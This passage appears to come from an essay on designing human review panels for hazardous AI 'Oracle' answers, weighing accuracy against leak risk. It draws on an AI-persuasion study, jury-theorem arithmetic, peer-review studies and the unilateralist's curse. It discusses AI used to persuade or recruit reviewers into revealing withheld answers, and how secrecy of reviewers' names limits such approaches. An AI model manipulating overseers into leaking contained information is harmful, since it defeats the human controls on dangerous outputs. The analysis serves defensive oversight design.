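In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text chat with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was estimated to be more persuasive than AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised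 the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers limited AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it only matched debaters who had trained against it. This may limit its use as a recruiter, because a machine posing as a human friend would have to write at human speed. But it would still argue as well as a champion debater, and one operator could run as many copies as he could afford.

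The experiments did not test recruitment. The participants were volunteers paid to chat with strangers, and nobody asked them to break a promise or risk prison. Kuo relied on favours, company and the hope of a job more than on argument. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

The effects also faded. When the researchers questioned participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations disappeared after about four and a half months. Fading would protect a reviewer who thinks for a few weeks before acting, but not one who reveals the information during the conversation. The most likely target for a persuasive AI is probably a reviewer who already suspects that the public ought to have the information, because the AI could give him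 many reasons to believe it.

### Keeping the names secret

Suppose that an organisation employs 500 people, five of whom have read a dangerous answer, and that each employee has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a suspicious approach. An outsider who approaches staff one by one at random is ten times as likely each time to pick someone who reports him as someone who has read the answer, so his chance of reaching a reader without being reported is about 8 per cent. If he knows the five names and approaches one of them, the chance is 90 per cent.

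Keeping reviewers' names secret is valuable but difficult. If only a dozen experts could judge an answer about an unusual kind of lock, anyone who learns the subject can guess who sat on the panel. Other people who know the information can also reveal the names, as Greenglass did with his list of Los Alamos scientists. An organisation could ask reviewers to avoid countries where a hostile government might detain them, but a scientist who suddenly stops attending conferences abroad may attract attention.

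Secrecy also isolates people. A reviewer who can't tell his friends why he is worried is in much the same position as the spies who came to rely on their handlers. One study that Herbig quotes describes a spy's feeling that his handler may be the only person "who truly understands him". A panel that keeps its members' names secret should give them someone trustworthy to talk to, so that they don't turn to a recruiter for sympathy.

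Someone who has read only part of an answer may be safer if potential attackers know that he can't reveal the whole of it. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can win because his opponent knows he can't judge when to swerve. So an organisation that divides answers among its reviewers has good reason to announce this, though an attacker may not believe it.

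### What the organisation owes its reviewers

An organisation should tell reviewers about these dangers before they read anything, because they can't withdraw afterwards. It should also agree in advance what it will pay them after the panel's work ends. The Russian survey suggests that modest support can make people less willing to sell their skills, and supporting five former reviewers costs far less than supporting a whole country's scientists. The South African threat shows why the agreement should come first, because an employer who pays only after a threat gives the next dismissed employee a reason to make one.

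Reviewers also need to be able to report an approach without ruining their careers. Bergersen's fear of jail gave him a reason to keep quiet after he had taken money, which helped Kuo. If the organisation promises leniency to anyone who comes forward before passing on a secret, a reviewer who has accepted a few dinners has less reason to stay silent. Some reviewers would abuse the promise, but the organisation would hear about recruiters it would otherwise miss.

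People around a reviewer may need protection too. The bomb that killed Roshan also killed his driver, and the gunmen who shot Rezaeinejad as he came home from picking up his daughter at kindergarten also wounded his wife. A reviewer can accept the danger for himself, but his family has not agreed to it and may not know about it if his appointment is secret.

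## Do more reviewers judge better?

Each person added to a review panel is another who might leak the answer or be threatened. Organisations accept this risk because they expect several people to judge better than one. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this is true, in a result now called Condorcet's jury theorem.

Suppose that an answer is either dangerous or harmless, that each reviewer judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time, and that reviewers' mistakes are independent. On a panel of three, all three are right 51.2 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 38.4 per cent of the time, so the majority is right almost 90 per cent of the time. The majority is right 94 per cent of the time on a panel of five, 97 per cent on a panel of seven and 98 per cent on a panel of nine. As long as each reviewer is right more than half the time, the majority's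 accuracy keeps rising towards 100 per cent as the panel grows.

Most of the gain comes early. Going from one reviewer to three adds 9.6 percentage points, the next pair adds 4.6, and the two pairs after that add 2.5 and 1.4. Two extra reviewers can change a verdict only if the panel was split by one vote and both side with the minority, and this happens less often as the panel grows.

These small gains can still matter when there are many answers to judge. If 100 answers in 10,000 are dangerous, a single reviewer would release 20 of them and withhold 1,980 harmless ones. A panel of five would release about six dangerous answers and withhold 573 harmless ones, and a panel of nine would release two and withhold 194.

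### Mistakes that everyone makes

Condorcet's figures depend on the reviewers making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they trained in the same subject. Five locksmiths who have spent their careers worrying about picks and drills may all overlook what cold weather does to a lock. If one misses it, the others probably will too, so counting their votes doesn't help.

The table compares Condorcet's case with two less favourable ones. In the third column, each reviewer is still right 80 per cent of the time on average, but all reviewers misjudge the same tenth of the answers, and their other mistakes are independent. The last column covers only subtle hazards, which each reviewer recognises 40 per cent of the time.

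| Reviewers | Majority is right if mistakes are independent | Majority is right if one answer in ten fools everybody | Majority recognises a subtle hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 32% |
| 7 | 97% | 90% | 29% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% | 27% |

If reviewers share a blind spot, a panel of any size is right at most 90 per cent of the time, and five reviewers already come within about a point of that limit. With subtle hazards, extra reviewers make the verdict worse, because individual reviewers are usually wrong and a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority. A panel can't tell from its own votes which column applies. Five votes to release an answer could mean that it is harmless or that all five missed the same hazard.

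### The same papers, two committees

To test their review process, the organisers of the 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

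The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares decisions on 882 papers, each reviewed by two committees unaware of the duplication. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35 per cent.

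If every paper deserved either acceptance or rejection, one of the two committees was wrong about each of those 203. The committees were therefore wrong at least 11.5 per cent of the time on average, and more often if both sometimes made the same mistake. Most papers had at least three reviewers, and a majority vote of three independent reviewers, each right 80 per cent of the time, would be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. But some papers probably had no right answer. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting disagreements over papers that a committee had marked as close calls, the disagreement rate fell to 16 per cent.

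On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite conclusions. Independent reviewers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, working in threes, would produce only about seven such cases in 882. Close calls may explain some of the excess, and so may the discussions that reviewers held before the committees made their recommendations, since people who talk to each other tend to end up agreeing.

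In the best-known study of grant reviewers, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The study found no agreement about the applications' quality, in either the scores or the written comments. An application's result seemed to depend more on who read it than on what it proposed. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), the researchers were surprised that individual reviewers were consistent in their own scoring, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

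But the NIH had eventually funded all these applications, some at the first attempt and others after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that a comparison limited to strong proposals will often find no agreement even when reviewers can tell strong from weak. Using the full range of proposals sent to the NIH and to another American body, they estimated reliability above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which they considered good. The study by Pier and colleagues is therefore good evidence that experts struggle to separate similar cases, but only weak evidence that they can't tell very different ones apart.

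Cortes and Lawrence warned against treating agreement as accuracy. Two committees that accepted papers by bibliography length would agree perfectly even though they chose badly.

### How many reviewers a reliable score needs

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 135,000 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, rather than from differences between reviewers or from chance. For a single review, reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders.

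Averaging several reviews cancels some of the noise. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

At the funder with the most reliable reviews, where r was 0.29, reliability is 0.62 with four reviewers, 0.77 with eight and 0.87 with sixteen. Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. Reaching it would take eight to fourteen reviewers per application, but these funders used three to five on average.

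Hesselberg and colleagues also found that only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement came from lasting differences between reviewers, such as some being stricter than others. Adjusting every score for its reviewer's strictness would have cut disagreement by about 1.5 per cent. Most of the rest of the variation depended on the application or on how a particular reviewer read it. Replacing reviewers who seem unreliable would therefore achieve little. The researchers expected clearer criteria and more time for each review to help more.

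Others have reached very different numbers. *Menage a Quoi?* by Snell (2015) used 100 applications for Canadian research fellowships, each with nine independent reviews. Snell simulated panels of up to 21 people by repeatedly drawing random reviews from each set of nine, and found that five reviewers was a practical optimum, after which each extra reviewer made decisions only slightly more consistent. With three reviewers or fewer, luck played a larger part. It mattered most for applications in the middle of the range, but small panels were also more likely to reject some of the strongest applications and accept some of the weakest.

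At the other extreme, *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* argues that the four reviewers recommended by an NIH advisory group are far too few for the precision the agency requires. Snell mentions an estimate of up to 38,416 reviews per application, the number needed to be 95 per cent sure of an average to within a hundredth of a point when individual scores typically differ from the average by a whole point. A review panel only has to decide whether to release an answer, so it needs far less precision unless the answer is a close call.

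### Do experts agree about danger?

Unlike grant reviewers, who look for merit, a hazard panel looks for harm. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment included a task closer to the panel's, because reviewers could flag papers for possible ethical problems. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The expected overlap by chance was less than one paper, so the flags were not random, but each committee still missed most of the papers the other flagged.

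The two committees nevertheless made the same choice on 843 of the 882 papers, or 96 per cent, because both left most papers unflagged. If dangerous answers are rare, two hazard panels could likewise agree almost all the time and still disagree about nearly every answer that matters. To test its reviewers, an organisation should look at the answers that at least one of them wanted to withhold.

Beygelzimer and colleagues blamed the small overlap on reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag. Better instructions might have helped, and ethical concerns are a broader category than dangerous information. But people reviewing an Oracle's answers would face similar uncertainty, since nobody can list in advance every way a new answer might do harm.

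Experts on biological weapons disagree even about the rough size of the risk from AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the disagreement as substantial, citing a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), some experts think that the difficulty of getting equipment and materials, and of carrying out complicated procedures, would still stop most novices. Others think that access to AI makes developing a weapon somewhat easier than access to the internet alone does. Experts also disagree about whether AI mostly helps novices or people who already have the skills.

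This kind of disagreement would persist even if every reviewer read the answer perfectly. Two biologists might agree that each sentence is accurate but vote differently because one believes laboratory skill is the real obstacle and the other believes good instructions can replace it. A third biologist would add a vote but wouldn't settle which of them is right.

Experiments might settle part of the question. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring how much better people perform a task with AI than without it, using harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues write that such evidence is scarce because the studies can conflict with national security law or weapons treaties, governments classify much of the relevant data, and some researchers withhold their results because they are sensitive. Keeping this information from attackers also keeps it from the experts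 who have to judge the danger.

### One metallurgist or six more locksmiths

Reviewers from one field may miss a hazard that someone from another field would notice. Suppose the danger in an answer about locks is equally likely to be a matter of locksmithing, metallurgy or burglary. A specialist in the right field notices it 90 per cent of the time, and anyone else notices it 10 per cent of the time. With three locksmiths on the panel, the chance that at least one notices is 51 per cent. With nine locksmiths, it is 74 per cent. With one locksmith, one metallurgist and one burglary detective, it is 92 per cent.

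So three people from different fields do better than nine from one field, as long as the person who notices the problem can persuade the others. If the mixed panel decides by majority vote, it withholds the dangerous answer only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the three locksmiths, because the metallurgist usually sees the problem alone and is outvoted two to one. A mixed panel needs either a proper discussion or a rule that lets one member block release, though under that rule one member's false alarm can also block a harmless answer.

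The research on grants supports part of this reasoning. Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge to agree more than ordinary panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15 per cent more. The researchers suggest that specialists know more about the points on which informed people can reasonably differ, and note that very high agreement can be a sign that reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss. Groups whose members were closer in age or more often of the same gender agreed more, but only by a few per cent.

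None of this shows that mixed panels find more hazards. Specialists may disagree because they know something useful or because they are stubborn, and nobody in these studies could independently check who was right.

### What a reviewer can't see

Need-to-know rules can keep each reviewer from talking to the others or from seeing the whole answer. One of these restrictions probably does much more damage than the other.

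Grant reviewers seem to lose little by not talking. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) compared scores from several mock panels, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. Discussion raised agreement within each panel to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, which means the panels reached common views that were unrelated to one another. Biocompare's news report *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* quotes Pier asking whether it would be better for reviewers not to meet.

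Hesselberg and colleagues suggest this is partly because members may defer to a senior colleague or stay close to the first opinion they hear. Discussion also removes the independence that Condorcet's theorem relies on. In Snell's Canadian competition, reviewers had to submit their scores before they could see anyone else's, and about 70 per cent of the scores didn't change afterwards. A hazard panel could likewise have its members write down their concerns before the meeting, so that the metallurgist's worry is recorded before four locksmiths can dismiss it.

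Discussion may be more useful to a hazard panel than to a grant panel. Nobody can prove that a grant proposal deserves a 2 rather than a 3, but a metallurgist who has noticed how cold affects a lock can explain it, and the other panelists can check the reasoning.

Hiding part of the answer is harder to make up for. Suppose one page of the lock answer explains how a part shrinks in the cold and another explains what that part holds in place. Each page looks like ordinary engineering, so a reviewer who sees only one will almost always vote to release it. Adding reviewers to each page makes the wrong verdict more certain, as in the last column of the table. We can't estimate from the grant studies how often this would happen, because every reviewer in them could read the whole application.

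Separate answers can also be dangerous in combination. In January one panel may release an explanation of why the lock sticks, and in June another may release a list of the buildings that use it, without either knowing what the other has read. Tolman's committee presumably made such mistakes more likely by giving each reviewer only part of the declassification guide. Greenglass, who made parts for the atomic bomb without knowing what they were for, would have been a poor judge of which drawings to keep secret.

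Voting on a question in parts can change the verdict, even when every reviewer has read everything. Suppose an answer is dangerous only if it is correct, an ordinary burglar could use it, and burglars don't already know it. Of five reviewers, two think all three points are true, and each of the others rejects a different one. If the panel votes on each point separately, each passes four to one, and the answer counts as dangerous. If the panel votes directly on whether the answer is dangerous, it votes three to two for release. Scholars of voting call this the doctrinal paradox. A panel that gives each point to a different specialist has in effect chosen the first method, and no specialist weighs all three points together.

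### The case for a few good experts

A small panel of accurate reviewers can do as well as a larger panel of less accurate ones. Three independent reviewers who are each right 90 per cent of the time reach the correct majority verdict 97 per cent of the time, about as often as seven who are each right 80 per cent of the time. One reviewer who is right 95 per cent of the time does slightly better than the majority verdict of five who are each right 80 per cent of the time. If very good judges of a particular hazard are rare, adding ordinary ones with equal votes could make the panel less accurate.

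There is also evidence that expert panels often judge well. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, from Science in the Classroom, describes a study of more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, in which applications with better review scores consistently led to better results. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that experts, usually in groups of three, agreed closely on a large set of applications for European Union research grants, both before and after they met.

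Both results have limits. The American study included no rejected applications, so it can't show how many good ones the panels turned away. The European researchers thought the high quality of the applications might partly explain the agreement. When most applications deserve similar scores, reviewers will give similar scores even if they can't tell which is best. In Norway, the funder whose reviewers' scores differed least also had the least reliable reviews, for much the same reason.

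A more promising argument is that experts are better at finding faults than at ranking good work, and a hazard panel's job is to find faults. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best ones. Greater expertise made no difference. Cortes and Lawrence likewise concluded that the 2014 conference was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Rejected papers with higher scores later received more citations, but scores did not predict citations among accepted papers.

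Part of this pattern arises by chance, because two panels that each reject most of what they see will often reject the same item and rarely accept the same one. At the 2021 conference, a rejected paper had a 15 per cent chance of being accepted by the other committee, and an accepted paper had a 51 per cent chance of being rejected. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 23 and 77 per cent, so the committees cut the chance of a reversal by about a third in both cases. When reviewers at that conference looked for ethical problems, which are a kind of fault, their lists hardly overlapped.

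Small groups may have an advantage if each member spends longer on the answer. In the Norwegian data, reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6 per cent less than ordinary panel members. The effect is modest, and less disagreement doesn't prove better judgement, but giving reviewers more time adds no new holders of the information.

Small groups of experts also lack feedback that grant reviewers can get. A funder can check ten years later what became of the projects it supported, but a panel that withholds an answer will probably never learn whether anyone would have misused it. Its members could serve for decades and become very confident without becoming more accurate.

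## How many people should read a dangerous answer?

A panel keeps a dangerous answer secret only if it votes to withhold the answer and no reviewer ever leaks it. By Condorcet's theorem, adding reviewers makes the right vote more likely, but it also makes a leak more likely. The best number of reviewers is the one that maximizes the chance of a right vote multiplied by the chance of no leak.

Let A(n) be the chance that a majority of n reviewers judges a dangerous answer correctly. If each of them independently has a leak probability of q, the chance that the answer stays contained is

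A(n) × (1 − q)^n.

Suppose each of five reviewers is right 80 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent chance of leaking. The majority withholds a dangerous answer 94.2 per cent of the time, and no reviewer leaks 95.1 per cent of the time, so the panel keeps 89.6 per cent of dangerous answers from getting out. The table gives the same calculation for other panels, all with an odd number of reviewers so that no vote is tied.

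| Reviewers | Contained if q is 0.1% | Contained if q is 1% | Contained if q is 5% | Contained if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.9% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 89.3% | 86.9% | 76.8% | 65.3% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 89.6% | 72.9% | 55.6% |
| 7 | 96.0% | 90.1% | 67.5% | 46.2% |
| 9 | 97.2% | 89.6% | 61.8% | 38.0% |
| 15 | 98.1% | 85.6% | 46.1% | 20.5% |
| Best odd panel | 15 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Best odd panel if one dangerous answer in ten fools everybody | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

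Adding two reviewers is worthwhile only if it raises the panel's accuracy by more than a proportion of about 2q. When q is 1 per cent, going from five reviewers to seven raises accuracy by 2.6 per cent and reduces secrecy by 2 per cent. Going from seven to nine reduces secrecy by the same proportion but raises accuracy by only 1.4 per cent.

The last row assumes that half of each reviewer's mistakes come from a blind spot that the whole panel shares. The result depends somewhat on how we model the sharing. If the panel votes identically on half of all answers and independently on the rest, the best sizes are 13, 5, 1 and 1. The difference between 9 and 13 reviewers matters little, because with such trustworthy reviewers the two panels contain almost the same share of answers. Kaniovski (2008) proved in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that when votes are positively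 correlated, enlarging a jury can even make its verdicts worse until it reaches a certain size.

The two right-hand columns seem pessimistic compared with historical leak rates. Over forty years, the rate among technical staff at Los Alamos gives a q of about 1.7 per cent, which makes the best panel five people. Grimes's lowest estimate gives a q of about 0.016 per cent, which makes it 23. If the two values are equally likely, the best panel is seven people, and it keeps 91 per cent of dangerous answers contained on average. The higher values of q might be realistic for an answer that a foreign government badly wanted and knew the panel had read.

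Other researchers have arrived at similar sizes without considering leaks. Angere, Olsson and Genot (2016), in *Inquiry and Deliberation in Judicial Systems*, simulated juries whose members share their reasons before voting, and found that adding jurors beyond 12 to 15 probably has a negligible benefit. In Quartz's *How to design teams to improve almost any decision-making process*, Mirta Galesic says that groups of people who are very good at most tasks but occasionally make errors often work best with three to fifteen members.

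Galesic's argument depends on groups facing a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018) quotes the underlying research, which found that a larger group can lose more accuracy on the hard tasks than it gains on the easy ones. Suppose a quarter of dangerous answers are subtle, and each reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of recognising a subtle one and an 80 per cent chance of being right about any other. The best panel would then have 11 members even if nobody ever leaked, and five with a q of 1 per cent.

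### When the extra reviewers are worse

An organisation normally appoints its best judges first, so a larger panel tends to have a lower average accuracy. *Optimum committee size* (Karotkin and Paroush, 2003) examines whether Condorcet's claim still holds when a team's competence falls as it grows. It describes the choice of size as a dilemma between quality and quantity, and gives criteria and an algorithm for finding the best size.

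In an invented example, a lock panel of one is right 90 per cent of the time. The average member is right 85 per cent of the time on a panel of three, 80 per cent on a panel of five and 75 per cent on a panel of seven. The majority is then right 93.9 per cent of the time with three members, 94.2 per cent with five and 92.9 per cent with seven, so five is best if nobody leaks. If q is 1 per cent, three is best.

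*Are Two Better than One?*, by Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, gives a simple test for whether adding two weaker members makes a group's majority vote more accurate. A person's odds are their chance of being right divided by their chance of being wrong. The majority becomes more accurate if the two newcomers' odds, multiplied together, exceed the odds of the best existing member. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9, and someone who is right 75 per cent of the time has odds of 3. Adding two 75 per cent reviewers to one 90 per cent reviewer would therefore triple the number of people holding the dangerous answer without improving the verdict, because 3 times 3 is only 9.

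Libby and Glass (*The Calculus of Committee Composition*, 2010) started with three judges who were each right 80 per cent of the time. Adding judges who were right 70 per cent of the time improved the panel, but adding judges who were right 60 per cent of the time made it worse until 22 of them had joined. They then chose the panel size that minimised the total cost of judges and wrong decisions.

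That method transfers easily to a review panel, because a leak does roughly the same harm as a wrongful release. If q is 1 per cent, a wrongful release does 100 times the expected harm of adding a reader. From the scores at a junior figure skating championship, Libby and Glass estimated that a judge was right at most 76 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, nine judges would be the best number if the loss from a wrong result were 100 to 152 times the cost of a judge. The leak formula also gives nine reviewers if they are that accurate and q is 1 per cent.

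Libby and Glass also found that better reviewers can justify a larger panel, up to a point. If q is 5 per cent, the best panel has one reviewer when each is right 60 per cent of the time, three at 80 per cent, and one again at 95 per cent. The panel stays small at both ends of this range because extra reviewers add too little to justify the risk when they are often wrong, and are hardly needed when the first is nearly always right.

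An organisation with a limited budget can also give one reviewer more time instead of hiring others. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) compares one voter who spends all the available time studying a question with three who divide that time equally. Suppose the budget pays for 30 hours, and each reviewer starts with the 50 per cent accuracy of a coin toss and gains one percentage point per hour. One reviewer would reach 80 per cent. Three reviewers with ten hours each would individually reach only 60 per cent, and their majority would be right 65 per cent of the time.

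The three reviewers would have to learn more than twice as fast to match the single reviewer. Arrhenius and Markström think this is possible when members teach one another, as a geologist and a railway engineer might while planning a bridge. They assumed that accuracy rises in a straight line, which they admit is unrealistically efficient. But their model compares only the quality of the verdicts. When the answer is dangerous, using a single reviewer has the further advantage that one person holds the information instead of three.

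A panel that is too large does little harm in some models. *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2007) assumes that members decide for themselves whether to gather information. A committee above the best size does better than one two members below it, even though some members of a large committee leave the work to others. But on a hazard panel, a member who skims the answer and votes with his colleagues adds almost nothing to the verdict and may still remember the dangerous idea. If q is 1 per cent, a panel of 25 keeps fewer dangerous answers contained than a single reviewer does.

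### What the containment formula leaves out

The formula measures containment but leaves out the value of harmless answers, which are the reason for having an Oracle. On containment alone, the best number of reviewers is zero, because nobody can leak a file that the organisation deletes unread.

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, reviewers judge both kinds correctly 80 per cent of the time, and q is 1 per cent. A panel of seven wrongly withholds about 330 harmless answers, and about ten dangerous ones escape through wrongful release or a leak. A panel of nine withholds 194 harmless answers, but the number of dangerous answers that escape rises slightly.

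The best panel size depends on how much harm an escaped dangerous answer does. If one escape does as much harm as 100 harmless answers do good, the best panel has nine reviewers. If it does as much harm as 1,000 do good, the best panel has seven, but deleting all 10,000 answers unread would be better still. Review is worthwhile only if the harm of one escape is less than about 970 times the value of a harmless answer. If the harm is very small, the organisation could save its reviewers' time by releasing everything unread.

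The value of an answer is hard to measure, and the worst hazards are perhaps many millions of times worse than a useful answer about locks, rather than 1,000 times worse. The formula also gives every leak the same weight, although a leak in thirty years may do less harm than a release tomorrow. But an organisation can't repair the harm from a leak it never hears about.

### Who gets to release the answer

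The panel's release rule, which turns votes into a decision, affects the result as much as the panel's size does. The table below shows the results for five independent reviewers under four rules, if each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time.

| Who can release an answer | Dangerous answers released | Harmless answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 67% | 0.03% |
| Any three members (a majority) | 6% | 6% |
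| Any four members | 0.7% | 26% |
| Only all five together, so that one member can veto | 0.03% | 67% |

The first row shows the unilateralist's curse, a term from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When several people can each take an action alone, and each judges honestly whether it would be good for everyone, the most optimistic person decides the outcome. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one has badly overestimated the benefits. Although nobody in the table is careless or selfish, the panel still releases two in three dangerous answers, and a panel of nine would release 87 per cent.

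In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful by an amount equal to the typical size of the error, one person mistakes it for a good one about 16 per cent of the time. If each person can act alone, the chance that somebody does is about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five. A majority vote of the five would approve the action only 3 per cent of the time.

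A veto produces the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues illustrated it with the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld promised to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess did not, so he stayed dead. In the last row of the table, five reviewers who each have a veto together withhold two-thirds of harmless answers, and nine would withhold 87 per cent.

If q is 1 per cent, three reviewers who can each veto a release nevertheless contain 96 per cent of dangerous answers, compared with 90 per cent for the best panel that votes by majority. But they also withhold 49 per cent of the harmless answers, while the majority panel withholds 3 per cent. That seems reasonable for answers that could cause a catastrophe, provided the organisation can get its ordinary information elsewhere. Angere and colleagues concluded from their simulations that juries should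 never require more than a simple majority, but they designed their measure of a good verdict for criminal trials.

People who hold a veto can also use it more sparingly. Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone who can block an action alone to imagine that everyone else on the panel supports it, and to object only if it still seems bad. This works when disagreement is mostly random error, but it would be poor advice for the metallurgist on the lock panel, who objects because she has noticed something the locksmiths can't see. She should explain her reason first, which is safe because the others have already read the answer.

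Outside the panel, discussion is not always safe. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that when people disagree about whether to disclose something, sharing the information to settle the disagreement may itself disclose it. They also considered letting the tallest person decide alone. This removes the unilateralist's curse and performs nearly as well as much more elaborate methods, but it does not protect against that person's bad judgement. On a review panel, this rule would make every other reader unnecessary, so the organisation should appoint one reviewer instead.

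### The release power that no rule grants

A panel may require five votes to release a withheld answer officially, but any reader can leak it by telling somebody. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to leaks even when it doesn't apply to the official vote. Promises of secrecy and the fear of prison make readers reluctant to leak but don't remove their ability to.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat used dangerous knowledge for reasons that most people would respect. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues about his idea. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with single-handedly triggering Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat's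 judgement changed twice in a few years, and a reviewer who agrees with the panel today may disagree with it in 2040.

A reviewer's chance of leaking an answer probably depends on how she voted. Suppose someone who thinks a withheld answer is harmless has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it, and someone who thinks it is dangerous has a 0.1 per cent chance. If 20 per cent of reviewers misjudge a dangerous answer, the average leak probability is 1.08 per cent, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from reviewers who voted for release. An organisation could reduce its risk a good deal by persuading the reviewers who were outvoted. This is more important when there is a veto, which can leave four people holding an answer they all think the public should have.

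Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. In one version, they would keep their own opinions but follow the group's decision. A reviewer would then not leak an answer the panel has voted to withhold, even if she is sure the panel is wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most people with access to those documents presumably thought he shouldn't have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay responding to the paper, emphasises the paper's concession that history may not favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also suggest that an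 imaginary vote on the leak could include outsiders, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. A reviewer can't easily imagine such a vote on a dangerous answer, because outsiders would need to know the answer to judge it. She could still ask herself whether householders would want burglars to have it.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong thought the curse matters most for new technologies, weakly regulated areas and rare but extreme disasters. A dangerous answer from an Oracle could fall into all three categories, and there are no later trials to catch the mistake once it is released.

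### One permanent panel or many

So far each panel has judged one answer. An organisation that withholds hundreds of answers must also decide whether the same people should read them all. Suppose it withholds 200 answers, five people read each one, and each reader has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a leaker who reveals everything they have read.

| Who reads the 200 answers | Answers each person reads | Chance that at least one answer leaks | Average number of leaked answers |
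|---|---|---|---|
| The same 5 people | 200 | 4.9% | 9.8 |
| 50 people in rotation | 20 | 39% | 9.8 |
| 1,000 people, each serving once | 1 | Over 99.9% | 9.8 |

Each answer always has five readers, so the average loss is the same in every row and only the distribution of losses differs. With the permanent panel, the organisation usually loses nothing, but one leaker can reveal all 200 answers. With 1,000 reviewers, it will almost certainly lose some answers but not most of them.

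Whether a permanent panel or rotation is better depends on the kind of harm. If a single answer is enough to cause a catastrophe, the organisation should minimise the chance of any leak, which favours the permanent panel. If the answers are moderately harmful individually but much worse in combination, rotation is safer because no one person can leak them all. An organisation with both kinds of answer could keep a tiny permanent panel for the most dangerous ones and rotate reviewers for the others.

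Rotation has practical disadvantages. The organisation has to find and check many more reviewers, and the fiftieth best expert on locks is probably much worse than the fifth. Nobody on a rotating panel remembers what the organisation released in January, so members may not notice that an answer in June supplies the missing part. A permanent panel would notice, but its members become more attractive to a recruiter over time, since any one of the five could reveal everything.

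The assumption that a leaker reveals everything is also too strong. An accidental slip usually gives away one answer, and someone who leaks from conscience may reveal only the answer that troubles him. If all leaks were like these, a permanent panel would lose answers one at a time, as a rotating panel does. The danger specific to a permanent panel comes from spies, who sell whatever they have, and from coercion.

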